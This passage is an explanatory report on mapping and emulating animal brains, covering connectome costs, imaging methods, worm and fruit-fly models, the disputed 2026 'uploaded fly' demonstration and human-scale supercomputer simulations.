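The larval figures come from Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*, and the adult female's synapse count comes from Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal’s brain*. Synapse counts are hard to compare because a fly synapse usually has one sending site and several receiving ones. In the male fly, software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. The 300 million connections cited in news reports seem to be receiving sites. The 125 million in the table is about 40.1% of the 312 million, so it probably includes only connections between proofread neurons.

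In 2026 the largest finished brain map was still of a fruit fly. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the publication of the male fly map in *Cell* on 3 September and called it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The mouse and human blocks contain more synapses, but researchers have proofread only a small part of each. Another team had recently released a complete map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord.

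The mouse block came from MICrONS, the programme IARPA funded in the hope of improving machine learning. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine first recorded activity in the tissue while the mouse watched films and YouTube clips. The Allen Institute then cut the same cubic millimetre into more than 25,000 layers and imaged them, as Lab Manager describes. The resulting dataset combines the wiring and the activity of the same neurons. *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, says the work took more than 150 scientists seven years and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. The block is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, so most of the axons in it start outside it.

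The human sample is an even smaller fraction of a brain, about one millionth. Surgeons removed it while treating a patient's epilepsy, so the tissue may not be entirely typical. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

Larval zebrafish could provide the first complete map of a vertebrate brain. Their brains are small and the larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record the activity of most of the neurons while the fish is alive. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons put the cost at more than $10 million since 2019 and expected a full connectome in 2026. By September, a preliminary version of the dataset existed, but the fully proofread map was not yet finished, according to Januszewski and Jain.

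Researchers are also working to map larger pieces of the mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme to develop tools for brain-wide mapping. Two of its projects each aim to map 10 mm³, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. One of them, a $33 million project led by Harvard, seems to have lost some of its federal support in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work has continued.

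### What a mouse map would cost

Wellcome, a British health research charity, published the best-known estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain in its 2023 report *Scaling up connectomics*. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years and recommended cutting that drastically.

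Imaging 70 million neurons would cost about $3 to $4 per neuron, and proofreading them would cost between $100 and $300 per neuron. A microscope images all the neurons in its path together, but a proofreader has to follow them individually. The proofreading estimate works out at about three hours per neuron, far less than the 40 hours for the hardest mouse neurons, presumably on the assumption that most neurons are smaller and simpler.

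E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research group in the United States, adds $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation. It says that human proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, but on these figures the share rises from about 86% at the low end of Wellcome's range to 95% at the top. Proofreading is the main cost either way, but E11 Bio has a reason to quote the higher share because it is developing a way to avoid proofreading.

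The imaging estimate is also uncertain. One of the American projects plans to use two 91-beam microscopes to image up to 10 mm³ in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, at least twice Wellcome's estimate.

Automated proofreading could change the total far more than that. In 2025 Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join fragments into neurons. A second network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, then scores whether each result has a plausible shape. A join that gives a neuron two main axons, for instance, should get a low score. Its developers reported that PATHFINDER increased proofreading speed 84-fold.

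Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. But the saving may be smaller. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would need about 3,700 person-years, compared with 1,250 if Wellcome's 100,000 person-years are divided by 80.

Both calculations assume that the 84-fold gain holds for a whole brain. That figure comes from a preprint and from high-quality images made with one method. Brain regions differ, and a whole-brain scan will probably contain damaged areas where tracing is harder. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain reported that training on synthetic neurons had made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that mapping a fly brain still took years of human effort. By then automation had greatly reduced the estimated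 cost of mapping a mouse brain, but no one had used it to complete a map.

Schons expects the first wiring map of a mouse brain to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones to cost tens of millions. Elsewhere in the same essay, he describes a path to a full map in about five years for $100 million. These figures are his guesses and depend on proofreading becoming almost fully automatic.

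By Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates, the price per neuron for small animals has fallen about 99.4% in four decades, from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish, in 2025 dollars. This trend is a poor guide to the price for mammals, whose neurons are much larger. A mouse map would cost $1 billion at $14 per neuron. Mapping a human brain for the same amount would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

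### Expanding the tissue

A cheaper approach is to enlarge the tissue and image it with an ordinary light microscope. These microscopes cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is several times the width of the thinnest axons. In expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, researchers soak a thin section of fixed tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. If the tissue expands 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary microscope to distinguish them.

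LICONN, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, is probably the strongest demonstration so far. Its developers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced the neurons with the kind of software electron microscopists use and reported similar accuracy. The scan took 6.5 hours and covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, one microscope would need about 370 years to scan a mouse brain.

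The microscope was a standard, fairly inexpensive model, so many could be used at once. A hundred could do the job in under four years if the expansion worked equally well everywhere. Uneven swelling is a weakness of the method because it distorts the tissue and makes neighbouring sections harder to fit together.

Another light microscopy system, ExA-SPIM, is faster but has lower resolution. It records 946 million voxels a second and has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in 24 hours for each colour. The hardware costs about $175,000 to $250,000. It can follow sparsely labelled neurons across the brain, but it resolves only about 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is too coarse to separate densely packed axons. Nobody has yet imaged a whole brain at this speed with LICONN's resolution.

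### Giving each neuron a label

Barcoding makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron genes for a random combination of marker proteins. After the subject dies, they stain the proteins one after another and read the combination at any point along the cell. If an axon disappears in a damaged slice and two candidates emerge on the other side, the barcode shows which one to follow.

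E11 Bio's version, PRISM, uses 18 proteins and expands the tissue fivefold. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, it improved the accuracy of automatic tracing eightfold over single-colour labelling. It also matched fragments of neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ or about 262,000 possible barcodes. Even in the best case, about 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each barcode. Two neurons with the same barcode will usually be far apart, which makes the overlap less of a problem. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 25 proteins would still leave roughly 10 million neurons, or about one in 8,000, sharing a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

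Delivery is a bigger problem, because the best virus cited for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Living neurons also have to make the marker proteins, so researchers could not barcode the brain of someone who had already died. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain beforehand.

Some groups use strands of RNA or DNA as barcodes for neurons and read them with a sequencing machine. This can show where more than 100,000 neurons send their axons in one experiment. It is much worse at showing which neurons connect, and has done so for only hundreds of neurons, because the barcodes are hard to deliver to synapses and read there.

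### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so an X-ray scan needs far fewer cuts. One method has imaged a block of 0.06 mm³ at a resolution better than 100 nanometres. Another has shown individual synapses at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but only in specially prepared frozen samples, and it is too slow for a whole brain. Both need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on the few that exist.

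An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE, unrelated to DARPA's chip programme of the same name, plans to image an entire human brain this way. It has reached a speed of 1 mm³ per minute, at which a human brain would take a little over two years. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is too coarse to show synapses or the thinnest axons, so the images will show where cells are and where large bundles of fibres go. Scanning expanded tissue with X-rays might reveal the finer structures, but this is still a theoretical proposal.

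Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) conclude in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that mapping a mouse brain might be possible in the near future, though none of the technologies is fully mature. That seems reasonable for electron microscopy, which mainly needs more machines and cheaper proofreading. Light microscopy would first have to cover volumes hundreds of thousands of times larger than its best dense scan.

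### What a wiring map leaves out

The most obvious gap in an electron microscope map is synaptic strength. The images show how many synapses join two neurons and how large each one is, and larger synapses tend to be stronger. But strength also depends on how much transmitter the sending neuron releases and which receptors the receiving neuron has, and the images show little of either. A modeller with only the map usually has to assume that ten synapses have ten times the effect of one.

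It is easier to work out whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Software can predict a fly neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, as it did for the male fly. Molecular labels can also show the difference directly. The LICONN team stained separate proteins that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses and saw them in the same images as the neurons' shapes. The team also trained a network to predict the locations of some of these proteins from shape alone, and its predictions were highly accurate on images not used in training. If this works for many proteins, researchers could stain a few sample blocks and infer where the proteins are in the rest.

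Receptors and ion channels are harder because there are so many types. Expansion methods have labelled more than 20 proteins in a single mouse specimen by repeatedly staining and imaging it, but each round takes time and can damage or shift the tissue. Nobody knows how many proteins an emulation would need, and Schons warns that it might be hundreds.

Gap junctions, the electrical connections between cells, are only about 2 nanometres wide, so electron microscopists often miss them. Labelling the protein that forms their channels makes them much easier to find. LICONN has shown this for connexin-43, a protein in the junctions of astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Mapping the junctions between neurons would probably require labels for other proteins.

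Labels could show which cells make a neuromodulator and which have receptors for it, and so which cells it could affect, but not how much of it was present while the animal was hungry or frightened. That requires measurements in living animals, and researchers have validated fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the more than 200 neuromodulators and related signalling molecules.

Glia do appear in the images. BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?* reports more than 200,000 cells in the MICrONS block. Only about 120,000 are neurons, so most of the others are presumably glia and blood vessel cells. Researchers can trace the shapes of glia and see which synapses the glia touch, but can't tell from an astrocyte's shape how it changes the activity of nearby neurons.

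A map also records the brain at a single moment, although the wiring keeps changing. Researchers cannot scan the same brain again later, and comparing different animals is a poor substitute because their experiences differ. Nobody has yet measured how much synaptic wiring varies between mice. Researchers can still learn something about plasticity by combining a map with other evidence. In 2026 a team led by Columbia University used this approach on part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain to explain how a circuit there learns to predict what the fish will sense.

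## Tests of brain models against living animals

A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain, built from little more than a wiring map, correctly predicted many of the neurons that make the fly extend its proboscis to drink. The same approach works poorly for the roundworm, even though biologists have had its wiring map since 1986. No model of any animal has reproduced more than a few behaviours. The most lifelike demonstration so far used software that was not copied from a brain to move the legs.

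### Recording a living brain

Calcium imaging is the most common way to record large numbers of neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it is active, so researchers modify an animal's genes to make its neurons glow when calcium rises, then film the brain through a microscope. This method can record tens of thousands of cells or more at once. But the calcium signal is slow, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that such recordings often capture only 1 to 30 images a second. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so a rapid burst of spikes may appear as one long glow.

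Electrodes detect individual spikes with millisecond precision, but only in cells close to the probe. The best probes record from a few thousand neurons at once. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage instead of its calcium, may eventually combine the precision of electrodes with the wide coverage of calcium imaging. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at close to the speed of spikes, but only for short periods.

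Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single spikes. The closest attempts used calcium imaging and covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm. Schons puts the share for the mouse at 2%. Zebrafish larvae are transparent. They also breathe through their skin for about the first two weeks, so researchers can hold them still in a gel without paralysing or anaesthetising them.

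The worm has far fewer neurons, but its brain bends and stretches as it crawls, which makes it hard to track individual neurons. One team filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, following roughly 150 neurons 1.7 times a second. In most larger animals, researchers have to fix the head in place, which rules out much natural behaviour. No recording in any species covers more than about a hundredth of the animal's life.

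### Why the worm map was not enough

The worm's 1986 map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, but a modeller also needs to know how each cell responds to its inputs. Most worm neurons probably send graded signals that grow or shrink with their voltage, rather than spikes, so a simple rule for when a cell fires does not describe them.

Researchers can measure these responses with a patch clamp, a fine glass pipette sealed onto a cell. They must first immobilise the worm and cut through its tough outer layer, and they can record from only one or a few cells at a time. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons, was not used in the worm until 2005. A model published that year, Virtual C. elegans, used machine learning to fill in the values no one had measured.

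OpenWorm, an international project launched in 2011, is the best-known attempt at a complete digital worm. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) say the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project combined models of neurons with a simulated soft body that moves through fluid. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team estimated others from similar channels in other species.

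The digital worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals travel only from its neurons to its body. Because no signals return, the neurons cannot respond to what the body touches or smells. Finding food by smell and learning from experience remain goals. Schons considers the project a remarkable achievement for its small budget, though he describes the behaviour of worm models as limited and often inaccurate.

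### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues reported the most direct test of the worm's wiring map in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They stimulated single neurons with light and watched which others responded. They used 113 worms with neurons that reacted to one colour of light and glowed under another. Every 30 seconds they stimulated another neuron for up to half a second while filming the rest of the head.

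The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. This is a minimum, because the team counted only responses consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test. Neurons joined directly by synapses were more likely to influence each other, as the map would suggest. But many of these pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly.

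A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the number of synapses between two cells does not fairly predict the response. The team therefore modelled the whole network from the wiring map, used gene activity to estimate which connections were excitatory, and repeated the stimulation in the model. The standard measure of fit, R², was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect match, so predicting the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

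Wrong connection strengths cannot fully explain the model's poor fit. Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with matching receptors. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in under a second.

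The wiring map matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, but still not well. The model's assumptions about timing and about how neurons respond may explain some of the remaining error. The animals were also immobilised, and their added genes slowed their crawling to about a seventh of the usual speed even when they were free to move.

These results are evidence that a worm can't be emulated from its wiring alone. They are weaker evidence about larger brains, because neuropeptides drift from cell to cell, and the distances are short in a worm only a millimetre long. Mammals use neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues suggest that the signals they carry may be slower or weaker over longer distances.

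Modellers have been slow to add these signals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 modelling study, also leaves out signalling outside the synapses. But the 2023 measurements give modellers data to test their models against. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its developers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the results with those from real worms.

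### A digital worm that finds food

BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024 by a Chinese group, adds the feedback from body to brain that OpenWorm lacked. Its simulated worm senses a chemical, the neurons respond, the muscles contract, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it crawls towards the source in a realistic zigzag. The simulated body has 96 muscles, and the brain has 136 neurons, fewer than half the number in a real worm. Each neuron is divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel.

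The model neurons are far more detailed than the data behind them. The developers checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings and estimated the properties of the rest from cells with similar roles. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between model neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlations typically missed by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This mainly shows how well the tuning worked, since the developers tuned the synapses to the same activity. It would be more impressive if the model could predict the 2023 stimulation results without being tuned to them.

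Another group ignored the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its 2024 project, which trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to about two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from 8,400 worms. Because the networks do not reproduce the worms' wiring, they are simulations rather than emulations.

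### A whole-brain model of the fruit fly

Wiring alone predicts much more in the fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents the Berkeley model, which responds to simulated sugar. The model includes 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and is based mainly on the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and a prediction of each neuron's transmitter.

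Every neuron in the model follows the same rules. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and if it reaches −45 the neuron fires and resets. Between spikes, the voltage changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5

with time in milliseconds. Here g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When a connected neuron fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then changes g by

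± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts,

with a plus sign for an excitatory neuron and a minus sign for an inhibitory one. With these values, a single incoming spike would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. In practice, many smaller inputs add up.

The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter, and the model needed no training once the team had set it. The other values came from the wiring map, the transmitter predictions and earlier work on flies. The team chose 0.275 so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

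The team runs an experiment by making a set of sensory neurons fire at random times with a chosen average rate and recording which other neurons become active over one second. It can also silence a neuron and see whether MN9 fires less. The table compares some of the model's predictions with results from real flies, in which researchers switched neurons on or off with light or measured their activity.

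| Test | The model's prediction | Living flies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cell types: do they respond to sugar? | all ten | all ten |
| Does activating each of these ten extend the proboscis? | eight do | all ten do |
| 106 cell types from the feeding region: does activating them lift the proboscis? | 11 do, 95 do not | 10 of the 11 do, and so do 4 of the 95 |
| 11 cell types: does silencing them weaken the response to water? | six do, five do not | 5 of the 6 do, and so does 1 of the 5 |
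| Two groups of antennal touch neurons: do they strongly activate a grooming neuron? | only one group does | only one group does |

The first two rows are the least impressive because earlier experiments had already given the answers. The model's best result concerned the Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier research had linked to attraction to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but would not completely stop feeding on strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then tested this in flies and found both effects.

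The last row is important because the team had set the free parameter using the feeding circuit, and grooming uses a different circuit. Both groups of touch neurons connect directly to the grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses, so someone looking only at the direct connections would probably expect both to activate it. But in the model, other neurons inhibit the grooming neuron when the second group fires.

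The wiring matters to these results. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the team randomly shuffled them.

### Where the fly model fails

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 106 of them came from the survey of the feeding region, where only 14 of the cell types tested moved the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" on these 106 would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time and found 10 of the 14. On the other 58 predictions, it was right 84% of the time.

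Many of the mistakes occur because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron at rest does nothing. The model therefore cannot reproduce what happens in real flies when an inhibitory neuron called Phantom is activated. The fly extends its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another neuron that was suppressing the response.

The fly model also failed to predict the effect of a neuron called Usnea, which flies need for a normal response to sugar. Neurons use a particular gene to make neuropeptides, and when the team blocked that gene in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced. The fly model therefore seems to share some of the worm models' trouble with neuropeptides, but this trouble matters less in the circuits tested so far.

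The model's results depend more on which transmitters are assumed to be inhibitory than on the free parameter. Raising or lowering the parameter by 30% reduced the model's accuracy only to between 85% and 88%. Glutamate can excite or inhibit fly neurons, but the team assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the survey rose from 1% to 16%.

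The developers do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate and rely instead on comparisons, such as whether adding a bitter taste makes MN9 fire less. The model's synapses never change, and it does not represent hunger, although a real fly's response to sugar depends heavily on whether it has eaten. The model does not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for even a minimal emulation.

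### Training a model to see

In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system using its measured wiring. The properties of the cells and synapses were unknown, so an algorithm adjusted them until the network detected motion well. The team then checked whether the artificial neurons behaved like the real ones. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that the model covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons, and that it could predict activity across the fly's motion-detecting system.

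Training a model of a fly's neural circuit to detect motion can make up for missing measurements, since real flies also have to detect motion and evolution has presumably made their neurons good at it. But the modeller has to know what a circuit does before training it, which is hard when the circuit has many functions or no obvious one. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in one such model and one in their own. With more parameters to adjust, training can find more ways to do the task, including some that the fly may not use.

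### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, describes flickering neurons shown beside the fly with the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

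The technical account that Eon Systems published on 10 March is much more modest. Those credited include Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley model and is now Eon's head of engineering. The team combined his model with the trained visual model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals from the body and sends back commands. The table shows where each behaviour came from.

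| Behaviour | From the wiring map | Trained or set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | activity of a neuron that promotes forward movement | leg movements, by controllers trained to imitate real flies; the link between firing rate and speed |
| Turning | activity of two neurons involved in steering | leg movements; how far the fly turns for a given firing rate |
| Grooming | pathway from the antennae to neurons that trigger grooming | a rule that "virtual dust" activates the antennae; the grooming movements |
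| Feeding | pathway from the taste neurons to MN9 | how strongly food activates the taste neurons |

The visual model runs during the demonstration, but Eon calls its contribution "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Only a handful of neurons connect the brain model to the body, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 that carry commands from its brain to its nerve cord. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is enough to show a fly walking, but an emulation would have to include the circuits that move the legs.

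Critics argued that realistic walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington, who connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. Her team trained an artificial network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring could not have contained instructions for using them, and the artificial network had instead learned to produce walking from whatever signals it received.

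Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. He said nobody could tell whether Eon's model was better than a random network, because the company had not published enough detail. Shiu partly agreed, saying the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

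The criticism is right about walking, but less convincing about grooming and feeding. Brunton's network could use the worm's signals in any way that worked, while Eon connected particular fly neurons to actions already linked to them by experiments. When virtual dust makes the virtual fly groom, the signal passes through a pathway that the 2024 study tested in living animals. The video therefore adds little evidence to that study. Eon could test whether the wiring matters by shuffling the connections and running the demonstration again, but its account includes no such test. Eon does warn against treating the virtual fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

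### Forecasting activity in zebrafish

Zebrafish researchers have a shared test for models that predict neural activity, which worm and fly researchers largely lack. The test, ZAPBench, was published in 2025 and uses recordings from the larva whose brain researchers are now mapping. A model is given part of the recording and must forecast what each neuron will do next. Some of the first models tested treated each neuron's activity as a series of numbers, while others treated the whole-brain recording as a video and predicted the next frames.

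Researchers have to compare a forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. Calcium signals change slowly, so this baseline can look accurate over the next second or two even though it doesn't model how the brain works. ZAPBench reported that its first models did better than naive baselines but left room for improvement.

These models did not use the fish's wiring, because the wiring map is unfinished. Once it is complete, researchers can compare a model that includes the wiring with one that does not. If the first makes better forecasts, the difference will show how much the wiring contributes. The test will still cover only activity like that in the original recording, so a model could do well but fail to predict how the fish would respond to an injury.

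Other zebrafish models cover single circuits or behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations based on wiring accurately predicted activity in part of the system that controls the eyes. Schons describes simZFish, a simple network with a virtual body and eyes that reproduces a larva's response to moving scenery. Its developers also built a swimming robot version.

### Why different models can fit the same data

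A model can match every recording of a brain and still have the wrong connections. Suppose a motor neuron's firing rate r depends on two other neurons, A and B:

r = w_A × a + w_B × b

Here a and b are the firing rates of A and B, and w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections. Sugar makes A and B each fire 50 times a second, and the motor neuron then fires 40 times a second. All three models below match this result.

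| Model | w_A | w_B | Rate with sugar | Rate with A silenced | Rate with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

B has no effect on the fly's feeding in model 1, promotes it in model 2 and suppresses it in model 3. If A and B always fire together, more recordings with sugar would not show which model is right. Silencing A would either rule out model 2 or leave it as the only candidate, but it could not distinguish model 1 from model 3. Silencing B would give a different result under each model.

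The problem grows with the number of connections. If a neuron has 30 inputs and the recordings contain only 10 independent patterns of activity, there are 10 equations for 30 unknown connection strengths. A wiring map helps by showing which strengths are zero, but it doesn't give the values of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and that researchers also need to stimulate or silence neurons.

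Real nervous systems also use the same wiring in different ways. In the group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, neuromodulators can strengthen some connections and effectively select one of several circuits. A model tuned to a single state might reproduce that state accurately but fail when the neuromodulators changed.

A single behaviour is even weaker evidence than a recording. The worm's zigzag crawl results from hundreds of neurons and muscles acting together, so many different sets of connections could produce it.

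### What a convincing test would measure

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation. They want emulations tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicting activity. After the Eon announcement, the Carboncopies Foundation also called for agreed success criteria.

A fair test would freeze the model before its developers saw the results. Another group would then stimulate neurons, alone and in combination, that the developers had not used to build or tune the model. The 2024 fly study came close to this with its survey of 106 cell types, but it measured only whether the proboscis moved. A stronger test would compare brain-wide activity and whole-body movement, in both hungry and well-fed animals.

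Damage is a particularly useful test because modellers cannot easily prepare for every injury. Researchers could destroy a few neurons in a living animal, delete the same neurons from the model, and compare the results. The comparison should continue for days, since a nervous system may partly compensate for an injury by changing its remaining connections. A model with the right wiring but no plasticity might match the animal at first and later diverge from it.

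Learning would directly test whether a model changes with experience as the living animal does. A worm that finds food near a particular smell later becomes more attracted to that smell. A faithful model should develop the same preference after the same number of pairings of smell and food, and lose it at about the same rate. The fly model would fail this test because its synapses cannot change. Tests of a human emulation would have to cover much longer periods, and Zanichelli and colleagues include learning over years in their scale of what a complete model should reproduce.

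The results also need a standard for how close is close enough, because animals of the same species differ. Even among worms of the same age and sex, up to half of the synaptic connections can vary from one animal to another. A simple score would be

difference between model and animal ÷ difference between two animals.

A generic emulation should score about 1, meaning that it resembles a real animal as closely as another animal does. A copy of an individual should score well below 1 against the animal it came from. Both should score much lower than the same model with shuffled connections, which would show that the resemblance depends on the wiring.

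The worm is the cheapest animal to test brain models against. In 2023, researchers proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs by systematically disturbing the neurons, and using the results to simulate the animal's full range of behaviour. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, but had not published a budget as of the 2025 report.

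## Simulations at mouse and human scale

The largest brain simulations now have as many neurons as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that they simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. That is nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as in the fly model that predicted feeding. But a program generated the human-scale model's wiring from statistics, whereas the fly model's wiring came from a real fly.

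### How a supercomputer runs a brain model

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. No single node has enough memory for a large brain model, so the program divides the neurons among the nodes and stores each neuron's incoming synapses with it. The program then advances the model in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. In each step, every node updates the voltages of its own neurons and determines which have fired. It sends those spikes to the nodes that hold the receiving neurons, which look up the affected synapses and adjust the neurons' inputs.

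The arithmetic in this cycle is easy. A node needs only a few operations to compute whether a neuron has fired. If that neuron has 1,000 synapses, its spike then has to reach perhaps hundreds of other nodes and change 1,000 numbers scattered across their memories. Processors fetch scattered data slowly, which makes the memory wall worse.

The network has a similar problem with small messages. Feng and colleagues ran 16 copies of their program on each node, and each copy had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sending the 357-byte messages one at a time would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

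Feng and colleagues dealt with this by bundling messages that were going in the same direction. They also used the time a spike takes to travel along an axon, which averaged 76 steps in their model. Because of this delay, the program does not have to send a spike at once and can wait until the network has room. In the more usual method, every copy of the program receives a large volume of spikes and discards those it does not need. The new method made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

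Adding nodes still brings diminishing returns. A simulation of half a brain ran about 3.7 times as fast on 9,216 nodes as on 2,304, close to the ideal of four. Doubling the number of nodes to 18,432 made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node then had too little computing to do while it waited for messages. The full model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory.

The full run sustained 24.4 petaflops, or 24.4 million billion arithmetic operations a second. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings with more than two quintillion calculations* gives the machine's speed on a standard benchmark as 2,198 petaflops, so the brain simulation reached about 1% of that speed. The benchmark is a poor match for brain models because its dense calculations keep processors busy, but the gap suggests that processors with faster arithmetic would do little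 to speed up the simulation.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

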